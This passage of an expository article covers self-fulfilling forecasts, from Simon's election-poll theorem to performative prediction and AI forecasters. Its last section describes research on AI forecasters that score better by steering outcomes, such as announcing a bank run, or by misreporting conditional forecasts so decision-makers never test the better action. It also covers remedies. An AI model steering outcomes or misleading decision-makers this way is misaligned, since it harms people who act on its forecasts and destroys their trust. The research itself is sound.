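The fact that votes come in whole numbers therefore does little to weaken Simon's argument unless many voters switch at the same point, a possibility Scriven had already raised. It matters much more in forecasts about one person, where an error of one vote makes the forecast entirely wrong. Simon's theorem is compatible with the arguments of Popper and MacKay, although Barrow rejected it to resolve an apparent conflict with them. An election result can fall within one vote of a forecast even though a single contrary person would falsify any forecast of their own vote, and Popper's argument concerned a machine predicting its own states rather than an election.

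### What a mathematical proof can establish

Aubert also denied that mathematics alone can establish a fact about society, even that something is possible. He added that the proof was redundant, because experience had already shown that published election forecasts can be correct. Simon replied to Aubert and returned to the subject fifteen years later in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (1997).

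Durlauf defends Simon by arguing that the 1954 paper answered a question about logic. People had asked whether a poll's influence on voters must make the poll inaccurate. One consistent model in which the poll influences voters and is still accurate shows that it need not, whether or not real voters behave like those in the model.

This is a good answer to Morgenstern, but much of Aubert's point about mathematics still holds. The theorem doesn't show that a self-consistent forecast existed in any actual election, since that depends on how the voters would have responded, which can be determined only from evidence about voters.

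The charge of redundancy is weaker. A poll may match the result because few people read it, or because its readers didn't care who was ahead. To show from experience that a poll can change votes and still be right, we would also need to know how people would have voted without it.

### What the forecaster has to know

Like the forecaster in the wheat market, a pollster has to know how people would respond to forecasts that nobody has published, and a wrong guess can produce a larger error than making no correction. If the pollster corrects for the underdog effect and publishes 53.6 per cent, but voters ignore polls, the candidate gets 55 per cent, exactly the figure the pollster would have published without the correction.

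Palacio-Vera finds it odd to assume so much knowledge in a theory of markets. Competitive markets are appealing largely because they are supposed to allocate resources without any authority having to collect all this information.

In 1964, Kurt Rothschild examined what happens when a forecast is wrong. He used the "cobweb" model of farming, in which farmers expect last year's price. In the wheat market described earlier, the price is 12 − 0.5e dollars when farmers expect e dollars. If the price starts at $6, it moves to $9, then $7.50, then $8.25, swinging less and less around $8. According to Palacio-Vera, Rothschild showed that the price still converges in this way if someone publishes a perfect forecast, as long as the market is already stable. With an imperfect forecast, the price never reaches equilibrium, whether farmers believe the forecast fully or only in part.

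Suppose a ministry forecasts a price of $9 every year, and farmers expect a price halfway between the forecast and last year's price. The market settles at $7.80, instead of approaching $8 as it would have without the ministry. The harm to the market is modest, because a forecast $1 above the equilibrium price lowers the actual price by only 20 cents. But the forecast is wrong by $1.20 every year.

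In Jordan's model, better data can leave the forecaster with no correct public prediction. This could happen, for example, if the forecast tells its readers something they didn't know. Suppose a forecaster knows whether the season will be wet or dry, and traders don't. If traders don't find out, wheat sells for $7 in a wet season and $9 in a dry one. If they do, they store grain in wet seasons and sell it in dry ones, and the price is always $8. A forecast of $7 or $9 would therefore reveal the season and make the price $8. If the forecaster always predicted $8, traders would learn nothing from it, and the price would be $7 or $9.

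If a forecaster announces $7 or $9, the announcement reveals the weather, so the price is $8. If the forecaster announces $8 every season, the announcement reveals nothing, so the price is $7 or $9. Yet a forecaster with no weather data could announce $8 every time and be right on average.

The 1954 theorem doesn't help here because traders respond to what they can infer from the forecast, and if it differs even slightly between wet and dry seasons, they can infer the weather. The forecaster can therefore get around the problem in this example by announcing $7.99 in wet seasons and $8.01 in dry ones, and be wrong by only a cent.

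### Crowds that learn from their mistakes

Palacio-Vera argues that a forecaster can sometimes manage without knowing how far people will believe a forecast. In his model, a large number of people repeatedly choose between two actions. After every round, each person adjusts their expectation of what the others will do part of the way towards what happened. If enough of them are hermits, who go against the crowd, the share of people choosing each action eventually settles at a level that depends on their incentives and not on their first expectations.

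The bridge example works in much the same way. Suppose commuters start out expecting 70 per cent of traffic to take the bridge, and each day move their expectation halfway to the actual figure. On the first day, 38 per cent take the bridge. Commuters then expect 54 per cent, and about 48 per cent take it. On the third day, 49.5 per cent take it. A radio station that keeps forecasting 50 will soon be right, even if few commuters believe it at first.

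But being right eventually is less than Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon had in mind. It is enough for commuters, who choose again every morning, but not for an election, which happens once. Palacio-Vera also requires that there be only one settling point, that random shocks not dislodge the group from it, and that the group reach it before that point moves. If everyone is a hermit and fully adopts the latest figure, the group in his model swings back and forth without ever settling.

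Trackers, who follow the crowd, make any forecast come true if they fully believe it. If they only partly believe it, the public forecast may be wrong even though the forecaster privately predicts the outcome correctly. In Palacio-Vera's example, a forecaster announces that seven-eighths of the group will cooperate, knowing that only half that proportion, seven-sixteenths, will.

Palacio-Vera concludes that the 1954 results are valid only for groups with a significant proportion of hermits. This is too strong if it means that other groups have no self-consistent forecast. When trackers believe everything they hear, every forecast is self-consistent. If the outcome is always half the announced figure, a forecast of zero still comes true. His model better supports the doubt that a forecaster could use the theorem without knowing how far people will believe an announcement.

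### Three correct forecasts with three different winners

The theorem guarantees at least one self-consistent forecast, but an election may have several. Suppose that without a poll Adams and Brown would each get 30 per cent of the vote and Cooper 40. Supporters of Adams and Brown dislike Cooper most, so they care which of the two has the better chance of beating Cooper. If a poll puts one of them ten or more points behind the other, half of the trailing candidate's supporters switch to the other. If the gap is smaller, proportionally fewer switch.

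| Published forecast: Adams, Brown, Cooper | Result | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 45, 15, 40 | 45, 15, 40 | Adams |
| 15, 45, 40 | 15, 45, 40 | Brown |
| 30, 30, 40 | 30, 30, 40 | Cooper |

A pollster who knows all this can publish any of the three forecasts, be exactly right, and decide who wins. Checking the forecast against the result would not reveal any favouritism. A pollster who wants to stay neutral might choose the third, since it matches what the result would have been without a poll. But after a small mistake, the forecast would no longer match the result. If the poll puts Adams one point ahead of Brown, Adams finishes three points ahead.

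The assumption that half the supporters switch is plausible. Cochrane (2016), in *If you can't beat 'em, join 'em*, cites research finding that half of voters in British elections voted strategically when they had the opportunity. But he also points out that Canada's New Democratic Party kept a core of supporters even when nobody could imagine it winning widely, so polls don't persuade everyone to abandon a losing party.

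### How far polls move votes

Two self-consistent forecasts can exist only if the vote changes as much as the forecast does between them. In the example, Adams's lead over Brown rises from 0 points in the third forecast to 30 in the first, and the actual lead rises by the same amount. Weak poll effects can shift the correct forecast by a point or two, but they can't produce self-consistent forecasts with different winners and leads that far apart.

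Some experiments have found that polls have large effects on votes. In a series of laboratory elections, experimenters showed participants only two of five polls, chosen to favour one candidate. This raised the candidate's average vote share by 16 percentage points in the first experiment, 8.6 in the second, and 6.1 in the third, even though participants in the third knew the selection rule. In a separate online experiment, seeing polls increased votes for the most popular option by 7 per cent on average.

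Evidence from real elections is less tidy. In Brazil's 2018 presidential election, technical glitches made some people vote after the first results had come out. Araújo and Gatto found a sizeable bandwagon effect among these late voters and no underdog effect. *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls?* describes a survey experiment in which people who learned that a party was gaining support became more likely to vote for it. Dahlgaard's *How election polls shape voting behaviour* lists studies that found bandwagon effects in the Netherlands, France, Austria and Germany.

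But Unkelbach, John and Vogel (2022), in *Jumping on the Bandwagon*, call the evidence mixed. They describe two analyses of survey data from Germany's 2005 election. The first found that polls led people to choose the leading party. The second, using a different method, found that polls affected only whether people intended to vote and which coalition they expected. A pollster would have to correct for these responses differently.

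None of these findings shows whether the response has a jump, because comparing people who saw a poll with people who didn't measures only the effect of that poll, not of other forecasts the pollster might have published. To look for Scriven's jump, experimenters would have to show different groups different forecasts, ranging from just below to just above 50 per cent.

Voters also respond to more than the latest number. The political scientist Matthew Barnfield (2023) ran six survey experiments in Britain with over 14,000 participants. People expected a party to do better when they were shown that its support had risen to a given level than when they were shown the same level without evidence of growth, even if the rise was well within the margin of error. Barnfield did not measure votes, but if votes follow expectations, a pollster would have to allow for earlier polls as well as the new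 one.

The effect of a forecast can also depend on how it is presented. Krause and Gahn's *How powerful are polls in influencing election outcomes?* describes a German experiment in which everyone saw the same poll estimates but only some saw the margins of error. In a close race, seeing the margins led more people to choose one of the two largest parties. A response function that depends only on P therefore leaves out something the forecaster needs to know.

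Published win probabilities are an extreme case. A candidate forecast to get 52 per cent of a two-way vote, with a standard error of two points, has about an 84 per cent chance of winning. Someone who mistakes the 84 per cent for a vote share will expect a landslide. After the 2016 US election, the statistician Andrew Gelman and Julia Azari advised publishing the expected vote share and its margin of error instead of a win probability. Gelman repeats this advice in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020).

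Such probabilities have since become much more common through prediction markets, where people bet on events and readers often treat the prices as probabilities. ACDC's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026) counted markets on 460 of the 470 congressional seats up for election in 2026. Two years earlier, the two largest platforms, Kalshi and Polymarket, had covered only 9 and 16 per cent of races. Before the vote, Fortune (2026) reported that election offices were discussing how to explain to the public that market odds are not polls or vote counts. Democracy Docket's *Election officials warn of the casino-ification of voting* raised the possibility, without measuring turnout, that long odds would discourage a candidate's supporters from voting. That is a plausible way for a forecast to help bring about the result it predicts.

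## How learning systems find self-consistent forecasts, and what these are worth

Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon imagined a forecaster who already knows how people would respond to every possible forecast. A machine-learning system usually starts without that information, but it can publish a forecast, record the outcome and try again. In 2020 Juan Carlos Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt proposed a framework called performative prediction for studying this process. Researchers have since found ways to reach self-consistent forecasts under much weaker assumptions than those of the 1954 proof, but they have also found that such a forecast can be nearly worthless.

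### Models that change their own data

Machine learning normally assumes that a model's predictions don't affect the data. A developer collects examples, such as records of past patients and whether they survived, and chooses the model with the lowest average error, or "risk", on them. In performative prediction, the data depend on the model. D(θ) is the distribution of data that appears once people use a model with parameters θ, the numbers that determine its predictions. D is a more general version of the response function R.

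*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives two examples from hospitals. If a model predicts that a patient will soon be back in hospital, staff may arrange extra care that prevents the return. If a model predicts that a patient will die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner list three differences between this framework and the work of the 1950s. First, economists studied a central forecast about a whole market, whereas a machine-learning model makes a separate prediction for each person, and these predictions change what people do. Second, predictions can change people's recorded features as well as their outcomes. For example, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes bank customers who alter their finances to get a better credit score. Third, the 1954 papers assumed that a perfect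 private forecast was possible, but a machine-learning model may fit the data badly even if nobody sees its predictions.

### Stable and optimal models

A model θ\* is performatively stable if no other model does better on the data that θ\* brings about:

Risk(θ\*, D(θ\*)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ\*)) for every θ.

It is performatively optimal if no other model does better on the data that the other model would itself bring about:

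Risk(θ\*, D(θ\*)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ)) for every θ.

A developer can check stability with data already collected, by refitting the model and seeing whether the error falls. Optimality is harder to check because it depends on what would happen under models that nobody has deployed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, since the data a stable model produces never show that another model would fit them better.

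In the election example, the self-consistent forecast of 53.6 per cent is both stable and optimal, because it has no error. When the outcome is uncertain, a stable forecast may not be optimal. In an invented example, a mortality model gives every patient on a ward the same probability of death, p. Doctors give up on treatment more readily as p rises, so the actual chance of death is 0.1 + 0.8p. Under squared error, the best forecast for any fixed set of data is the observed death rate, so the only stable forecast is p = 0.5.

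| Forecast probability of death | Patients who die | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.10 |
| 0.5 (stable) | 50% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 90% | 0.10 |

The stable forecast has the largest error of any forecast between 0 and 1. The extreme forecasts have smaller errors because they make the outcome easier to predict, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering, as opposed to learning. Forecasts of 0 and 1 have the same error, although 10 per cent of patients die in one case and 90 per cent in the other. An "optimal" forecast here is one with the smallest possible error, whether or not the outcome is good for the patients.

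### Publishing the last result as the next forecast

Developers usually deal with changing data by retraining, which means fitting a new model to the data that the last one produced. For a pollster, this amounts to publishing the last result as the next forecast. Suppose the same electorate votes every week and always responds to the forecast with, for example, the underdog effect from Simon's model, R(P) = 0.75 − 0.4P.

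The underdog effect could also be stronger, with R(P) = 1.25 − 1.4P. If the poll shows a dead heat, the candidate still gets 55 per cent, and there is still a self-consistent forecast, at about 52.1 per cent.

| Week | Forecast (%) when R(P) = 0.75 − 0.4P | Forecast (%) when R(P) = 1.25 − 1.4P |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0 | 55.0 |
| 2 | 53.0 | 48.0 |
| 3 | 53.8 | 57.8 |
| 4 | 53.5 | 44.1 |
| 5 | 53.6 | 63.3 |

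Each week, the forecast moves to the other side of the self-consistent one, and the gap between them is multiplied by 0.4 in the first case and 1.4 in the second. In the first case, the forecasts approach 53.6. In the second, they move further from 52.1 until they alternate between 0 and 100 per cent, the limits of a vote share. Retraining therefore finds the self-consistent forecast only in the first case.

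The 2020 paper gave a general condition under which retraining works. In words, the data must respond weakly enough to changes in the model, compared with how sharply the error rises as the model moves away from its best fit. The condition is

ρ = εβ/γ < 1.

Here ε is the most that the data distribution can shift per unit change in the parameters, β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes as the data change, and γ is the least upward curvature of the loss around its minimum. If ρ is below 1, retraining converges to a single stable model, and each round multiplies the distance to it by at most ρ. With squared error and a single vote share, β and γ are equal, so ρ is the steepness of the response, either 0.4 or 1.4.

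When there is only one number to forecast, a small change to the procedure fixes the second case. A pollster who moves only halfway towards the last result publishes 55, 51.5, 52.2 and then 52.1. Finding a stable model is much harder when the model has many parameters. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, proved that finding even an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete once ρ is slightly above 1, even with a quadratic loss and a linear response. That is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which nobody knows an efficient method. The lack of a practical method in the 1954 papers was therefore not just an oversight, since computing the fixed points in Brouwer's theorem is equally hard in general.

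### Replacing one correct forecast with a set of tests

Perdomo avoided this difficulty in 2025 by changing what counts as a correct forecast. In this setting, each case has some features x, such as a patient's age and smoking history. The forecaster announces a probability p, and the outcome y can then depend on x and p in any way. The forecast can affect the outcome but not the features.

A test is a rule c that gives each case a weight c(x, p). For a set of tests C, the forecaster is performatively multicalibrated to within ε (now a margin of error, not the sensitivity above) if

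|E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ ε for every c in C,

where E is the average over cases. The term y − p is the forecast error, so each test checks that a weighted average of the errors is close to zero. If c is always 1, the test compares the average forecast with the average outcome. If c is 1 for smokers and 0 for everyone else, it makes the same comparison among smokers only. A weight that depends on p can catch a forecaster whose high forecasts are too high and whose low forecasts are too low.

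Perdomo finds such a forecaster by using a harder problem called online calibration. In each round, the forecaster announces p, and an opponent who knows p then chooses y. For many sets of tests, existing algorithms keep the total weighted error after T rounds to roughly √T, whatever the opponent does. A public that reacts to forecasts is one possible opponent, so the guarantee covers it. The forecaster therefore doesn't need to know the response function, which can be discontinuous.

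After n rounds, the algorithm has used n forecasting rules. The final forecaster picks one of them at random for each new case. Perdomo proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its error on every test is at most

Regret(n)/n + 4√((log|C| + log(1/δ))/n),

where Regret(n) is the online algorithm's limit on total error over n rounds and |C| is the number of tests. With a √n algorithm, both terms shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so a hundred times as much data makes the error limit ten times smaller. This is the same rate as for estimating an ordinary average from a sample, where forecasts have no effect on anything.

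### How a forecaster can prepare for any response

The algorithms work by correcting past errors, an approach known as defensive forecasting. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) begins with the case where the only test compares the average forecast with the average outcome. The forecaster can pass this test by starting with 0 and then always repeating the last outcome. After T rounds, the two averages differ by at most 1/T.

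This works even against the contrary box that turns red if the forecast probability of green is above ½ and green otherwise. With green as 1 and red as 0, the forecasts are 0, 1, 0, 1 and the outcomes are 1, 0, 1, 0. Both average ½, although every forecast is as wrong as possible.

A second test, with weight p − ½, detects this failure. A forecast of 0 followed by green contributes −½ × 1, and a forecast of 1 followed by red contributes ½ × −1, so the average is −½ instead of 0. To pass this test against the box, a forecaster has to keep p close to ½, where the weight is close to zero.

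The K29 algorithm, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues published in 2005, can pass many such tests at once. For each possible forecast p, it computes a score S(p), the sum of its past errors (outcome minus forecast), each weighted by how similar that earlier case and forecast are to the present case and p. If S(1) is zero or more, the algorithm forecasts 1. If S(0) is zero or less, it forecasts 0. Otherwise S is positive at 0 and negative at 1, and the algorithm searches for a forecast where S(p) = 0.

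That last step uses the intermediate value theorem, as the 1954 proof does for a single price or vote share, but applies it to the record of past errors instead of the public's response. The forecaster can make S continuous by choosing a continuous measure of similarity, and so no longer needs the public to respond smoothly.

### Right on average and wrong every time

Perdomo presents the single test c = 1 as the guarantee that Simon, and Grunberg and Modigliani, wanted. Simon wanted one published figure to match the result of one election. Perdomo's description is accurate if the forecaster always announces the same number, but a forecaster that picks its number at random can meet the guarantee in a much weaker sense.

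No single forecast can come true if an electorate gives a candidate 48 per cent after a forecast above 50 and 52 per cent after any other forecast. Over many elections, a pollster who tosses a coin to choose between 50 and 50.1 will have an average forecast of 50.05 and an average result of 50, but each forecast will be wrong by about two points. Scriven's objection to Simon therefore still stands, although being right on average may be good enough for a hospital that makes thousands of forecasts to estimate how many beds it will need.

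Mixing can't make each forecast correct, because people respond to the number they hear, not to the coin toss that selected it. After a forecast of ½, for example, the contrary box is green every time instead of half the time. The mixture still passes the tests because a test with continuous weights treats ½ and a number just above ½ almost alike, so the errors at the two forecasts cancel. *Instance-Adaptive Online Multicalibration* (2026) argues similarly that ordinary calibration alone guarantees "surprisingly little" because it concerns only averages across the full sequence.

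### Calibrated forecasts that explain nothing

Perdomo also showed that a forecaster can pass these tests and still have about the largest error possible. In his example there are no features, and the chance of the event after a forecast p is

p + 0.01 if p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if p is above 0.5.

Every forecast is therefore off by exactly one percentage point. Suppose the forecaster announces 50 per cent in 500 cases and 50.1 per cent in another 500. The event then has a 51 per cent chance in each of the first 500 cases and a 49.1 per cent chance in each of the others. The expected number of events is 255 + 245.5 = 500.5, which equals the sum of the forecasts, 250 + 250.5 = 500.5.

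On a test with weight c, the average error is 0.005 × (c(0.5) − c(0.501)). If the weight changes continuously, the forecaster can make this error arbitrarily small by moving the two forecasts closer together. But all the forecasts are close to 50 per cent and the event happens about half the time, so they give no information about in which cases it will happen. Their average squared error is about 0.25, the same as for forecasting 50 per cent on every toss of a fair coin.

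A forecaster who always announces 0 does far better by the same measure, because the event then happens in 1 per cent of cases and the squared error is 0.01. Always announcing 1 also gives an error of 0.01, because the event then happens in 99 per cent of cases.

The mixture would fail a test restricted to cases with a forecast of exactly 50 per cent, because the event happens in 51 per cent of them. A forecaster who always announces 0 doesn't explain any variation between cases either, and its error is small because announcing 0 leaves very little variation. A developer can't tell from calibration whether a different forecast would have made the world more predictable. Whether greater predictability would be an improvement depends on what the event is.

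Perdomo also proved, more generally, that for yes-or-no outcomes and squared error, a forecaster that passes a suitable set of tests is performatively stable. Calibration therefore leads to stability, with all its limits, but not to optimality.

### Mixtures of models

In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) extended this approach well beyond calibration, to any "no-regret" algorithm. The average loss of such an algorithm over time ends up almost as low as that of the best fixed model in hindsight. They proved that picking at random among all the models the algorithm has deployed gives a stable mixture, meaning that no single alternative would have done noticeably better on the data the mixture produced. The proof holds even when features change as well as outcomes, and it requires no assumption about how people respond.

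Dropping the continuity assumption matters in practice because people often act on a cutoff. Farina and Perdomo give the example of Wisconsin public schools, where students receive extra help if their predicted probability of graduating is below a cutoff, so the actual chance of graduating jumps at that point.

With the contrary box, a forecaster who retrains only on the latest outcome switches between 0 and 1 forever. One who starts at 0 and then uses the average of all past outcomes announces 1, ½, ⅔, ½, ⅗, ½, 4/7 and so on, approaching ½. For this box, ½ is also the optimal forecast, with a squared error of 0.25, compared with 1 for a forecast of 0 or 1. But in Perdomo's example, almost the same mixture has about the largest error possible. Farina and Perdomo leave open which kinds of response make stable models optimal too.

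Their method can require many deployments, which is a problem for a company that can replace its model only a few dozen times a year. In a second paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), they reduced the number to roughly d log(1/ε), where d is the number of parameters and ε is how far from stable the mixture may be. Making the mixture ten times closer to stable now adds a fixed number of deployments instead of multiplying the total. If ρ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the models in the mixture gives a single stable model. But the method requires a convex loss, which rules out most neural networks, and d can be in the billions for a large model.

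### Ruling an outcome out

Some users need more than a calibrated probability. A doctor, for example, may want a short list of diagnoses that contains the right one at least 90 per cent of the time. In *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) studied when a forecaster can guarantee such a list at a stable model. Their answer depends on L, the most that the probability of any event can change per unit of change in the model.

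If L is below 1, the guarantee is possible, but the data required grows in proportion to 1/(1 − L)². A forecaster needs about four times as much data when L is 0.5 as when forecasts have no effect, and about a hundred times as much when L is 0.9. If L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee a useful list in every situation, however much data it has.

The proof compares two worlds. In one, the chance of "yes" is always slightly above the forecast, until it reaches a ceiling just below 1. The only stable forecast is then almost 1, so a useful list would contain only "yes". In the other, the chance is always slightly below the forecast, until it reaches a floor just above 0. The only stable forecast is then almost 0, so a useful list would contain only "no". But for any amount of data, the gap between chance and forecast can be small enough that the forecaster can't tell which world it is in,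 so the only safe list contains both answers and is useless.

As Mahrous and Di Pietro point out, this doesn't contradict Perdomo's result, because a calibrated forecaster never has to rule anything out. A forecast of 50 per cent can be perfectly calibrated even when the only list of answers that is right 90 per cent of the time contains both. Their impossibility result also concerns the worst case, so a forecaster may still succeed in a particular situation where L is above 1.

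Even with plenty of data, a forecaster may be learning from people who differ from those it needs to predict. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, consider an app whose developer has data only on existing users but wants to make predictions about future ones. Both groups may react to the predictions, possibly in different ways. In the worst case, existing users make the predictions come true while the wider population does the opposite, so the developer's data confirm a forecast that fails for almost everyone else.

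## AI forecasters whose own answers affect the outcome

Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon assumed that a forecaster who found a self-consistent forecast would publish it. An AI forecaster will do so only if its training favours that forecast. Rewarding accuracy, the obvious way to train it, can favour a different forecast.

### Rewarding accuracy

Developers usually score probability forecasts with a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster does best on average by reporting its true belief. One such rule, squared error, gives a forecast p a penalty of (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. A forecaster that believes the chance is 70 per cent has an expected penalty of 0.21 if it reports 70 per cent and 0.25 if it reports 90 per cent. Squared error is strictly proper because any report other than the true belief has a higher expected penalty.

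Language models already learn to forecast this way. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares five strictly proper rules as training rewards, using yes-or-no questions about events 7 to 90 days ahead in politics, business, sport and other news. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on forecasting agents, also relies on the fact that truthful reporting earns the best score on average under these rules.

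That property holds only if the forecast doesn't affect the event. The training questions in the first of these papers meet this condition because they are about news events that have already been resolved. The condition may fail when people consult a forecaster about next month.

### Why 100 per cent can beat the truth

Suppose that once a forecaster announces a probability p, the event happens with probability

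R(p) = 0.2 + 0.7p.

Setting R(p) = p gives p = 2/3, so 67 per cent is the only self-consistent forecast. As with the mortality model on the hospital ward, another forecast has a lower expected squared error.

| Announced probability | Actual chance | Loss from misreporting | Loss from uncertainty | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 67% | 67% | 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
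| 100% | 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) splits the loss into two parts. The first is (p − R(p))², the penalty for announcing a probability p that differs from the actual chance R(p). The second is R(p)(1 − R(p)), which is largest when R(p) is 50 per cent. When forecasts have no effect, the forecaster can't change the second part, so only an honest forecast minimises the loss. In this example, announcing 100 per cent adds 0.01 to the first part and takes 0.13 off the second. Announcing 0 per cent also gives a lower loss than the honest forecast.

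A weaker influence produces a less extreme distortion. If R(p) = 0.2 + 0.3p, the self-consistent forecast is about 29 per cent, but the lowest expected loss comes from announcing 12.5 per cent, after which the actual chance is about 24 per cent. For any straight-line response with slope s, a best forecast strictly between 0 and 1 satisfies

p − R(p) = s(p − ½).

The error is therefore zero only if the forecast has no influence or the best forecast happens to be exactly 50 per cent.

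### Other scoring rules

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved that every strictly proper scoring rule can fail in this way, so switching to a different one does not rule out the problem. For any self-consistent forecast strictly between the extremes, they construct a response function under which that forecast is the only self-consistent one, but a different report scores better.

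The construction begins with a public so trusting that whatever probability is forecast becomes the true one. Under squared error, a forecast of 90 per cent then has an expected penalty of 0.09 and a forecast of 60 per cent has one of 0.24, because the outcome is more certain at 90 per cent. The construction then weakens the public's trust slightly, so that the event's probability moves a tenth of the way from the forecast towards 60 per cent. Now only a forecast of 60 per cent matches the probability it produces. A forecast of 90 per cent produces a probability of 87 per cent, but its expected penalty is about 0.11, still less than half that of 60 per cent. Other strictly proper scoring rules may favour a forecast other than 90 per cent, but under each of them some true forecast scores better than 60 per cent, so the same construction works.

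If a response function is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, there is zero probability that a best report strictly between the extremes is also self-consistent.

For yes-or-no events, the problem can be partly solved if the designer knows a limit on how steeply the chance of the event can respond to the forecast. Some scoring rule will then keep the gap between the highest-scoring forecast and the actual chance as small as the designer likes. But Oesterheld and colleagues proved that under every rule with this guarantee, the penalty for the same small error varies enormously with the chance of the event. It may be huge when the chance is near two-thirds and almost zero when it is near a half. They warn that an AI system trained on such a rule might forecast much worse where the penalties are small. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make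 the gap arbitrarily small for every response function of a given steepness.

They also simulated how large the error could be under a quadratic scoring rule equivalent to squared error. With two outcomes and a linear response of slope 0.5, the best-scoring forecast can be wrong by as much as 25 percentage points. With five outcomes, they generated 1,000 random linear response functions and found the best-scoring forecast for 948 of them. On average, its distance from the actual probabilities was 0.100, roughly the effect of moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another, and its distance from the self-consistent forecast was 0.152. These are toy models, and nobody knows how closely they resemble a real forecaster's influence.

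In the paper's example, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers then decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent are all self-consistent. But if forecasts are scored by squared error, the paper's response function implies that announcing 100 per cent does better than any of them. A run then has about a 95 per cent chance, and the expected loss is 0.054, compared with 0.09 for a forecast of 10 per cent. Rewarding accuracy would therefore favour a forecast that would probably ruin the bank, even though the bank would probably survive a forecast of 10 per cent.

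### From an incentive to a forecaster that steers

A forecaster won't necessarily steer outcomes just because doing so would earn a high score. Training on past events never rewards steering, since no forecast can change an event that is already over. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists several other ways it could arise. A model might search through possible answers and pick the one with the highest expected score. Developers or markets might keep only the forecasters with the best records. Or a model that learned to score well on historical questions might keep pursuing a good score after deployment, when its answers do affect outcomes.

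The second of these doesn't require the model to plan. If two forecasters in the 67 per cent example are identical except that one announces 67 and the other 100, a company that compares their losses over many cases will keep the one that announces 100. Retraining on the latest results doesn't necessarily create the same pressure, because it can settle on a self-consistent forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues also found that prediction markets come close to self-consistent forecasts if each trader has little influence on the price.

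### Forecasting what follows from each response

One remedy is to forecast the outcome separately for each way people might respond. Boeken and colleagues use the example of an epidemic. A forecast of many infections is wrong if it leads the government to impose social distancing that prevents them, and a forecast of few is wrong if it leads the government to do nothing. But a forecast of many infections without distancing and few with it remains correct whatever the government does. J. W. N. Watkins's amendment to MacKay's secret forecast used a condition for much the same purpose. The method works reliably only if the stated conditions capture all of the forecast's influence. If people also choose to stay at home after reading it, they can still make the forecast wrong.

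Conditional forecasts create a new opportunity to mislead. In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from earlier work, a decision-maker chooses between two actions, the first with a 50 per cent chance of success and the second with a 25 per cent chance. If the forecaster is honest, the decision-maker picks the first action, and the forecaster's expected loss is 0.25. If the forecaster instead claims that the first action has only a 20 per cent chance, the decision-maker picks the second, and the expected loss falls to 0.19. The false forecast goes undetected because nobody tries the first action.

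Hudson removes this incentive by making two or more forecasters compete. Each receives its own score minus the average score of the others, and the decision-maker judges each action by the most favourable forecast for it. If one forecaster gives the first action 20 per cent and a rival honestly gives it 50, the decision-maker takes that action, and the dishonest forecaster loses by 0.09 on average. Steering towards a predictable result no longer helps, because it also makes the rival's task easier. Hudson proved that among rules that treat all actions, outcomes and forecasters alike, only this kind of zero-sum scoring can guarantee the decision-maker the best action and an honest forecast of its result.

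The proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. Hudson also ran experiments in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, where ordinary training explicitly rewarded models for influencing the choice. Those models became very accurate about the actions that the simulated decision-maker chose, but less accurate about the full set of actions, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. Zero-sum training avoided this problem, and it also reduced steering in models that had already learned to steer the decision-maker.

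Boeken and colleagues also propose penalising only misreporting. In the first table, a forecast of 67 per cent would then have a loss of zero, and a forecast of 100 per cent a loss of 0.01. The scorer doesn't know the actual chance but can estimate the misreporting loss without bias from two or more outcomes under the same forecast, so the method suits a hospital with many similar patients better than a single election. It treats all self-consistent forecasts as equally good, so it can't be used to choose between forecasts of a 10 and a 90 per cent chance of a bank run.

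### A forecaster with no stake in the outcome

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to keep the incentive out of training altogether. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, learns from a fixed set of data, and its developers may never reward or select a version for what happens after people see its answers. For example, they may not choose between two versions by comparing their errors in use, as the company above did when it chose the forecaster that announces 100 per cent.

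The system would still have to predict the effects of its answers. For any number a user might ask about, it would estimate the chance of the event if that number were released, which amounts to estimating the response function. Separate software would then look for a number that remains the system's forecast once released, which is the condition R(P) = P again. If several numbers qualify, the software would choose among them by explicit criteria that people can inspect, such as the lowest predicted risk of harm. If none qualifies, it could release the number that comes closest. It could also withhold any answer that seems dangerous.

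This makes the choice between self-consistent forecasts visible, but someone still has to make it. As in the election with three correct forecasts, the choice can matter a great deal. Bengio and colleagues imagine a point that moves one step left or right at a time. The system announces a probability between 25 and 75 per cent that the next step will be to the right, and that becomes the actual probability. It could announce 75 per cent whenever the point is left of position 10 and 25 per cent whenever it is to the right. Each forecast would be exactly correct, and the point would keep drifting towards 10.

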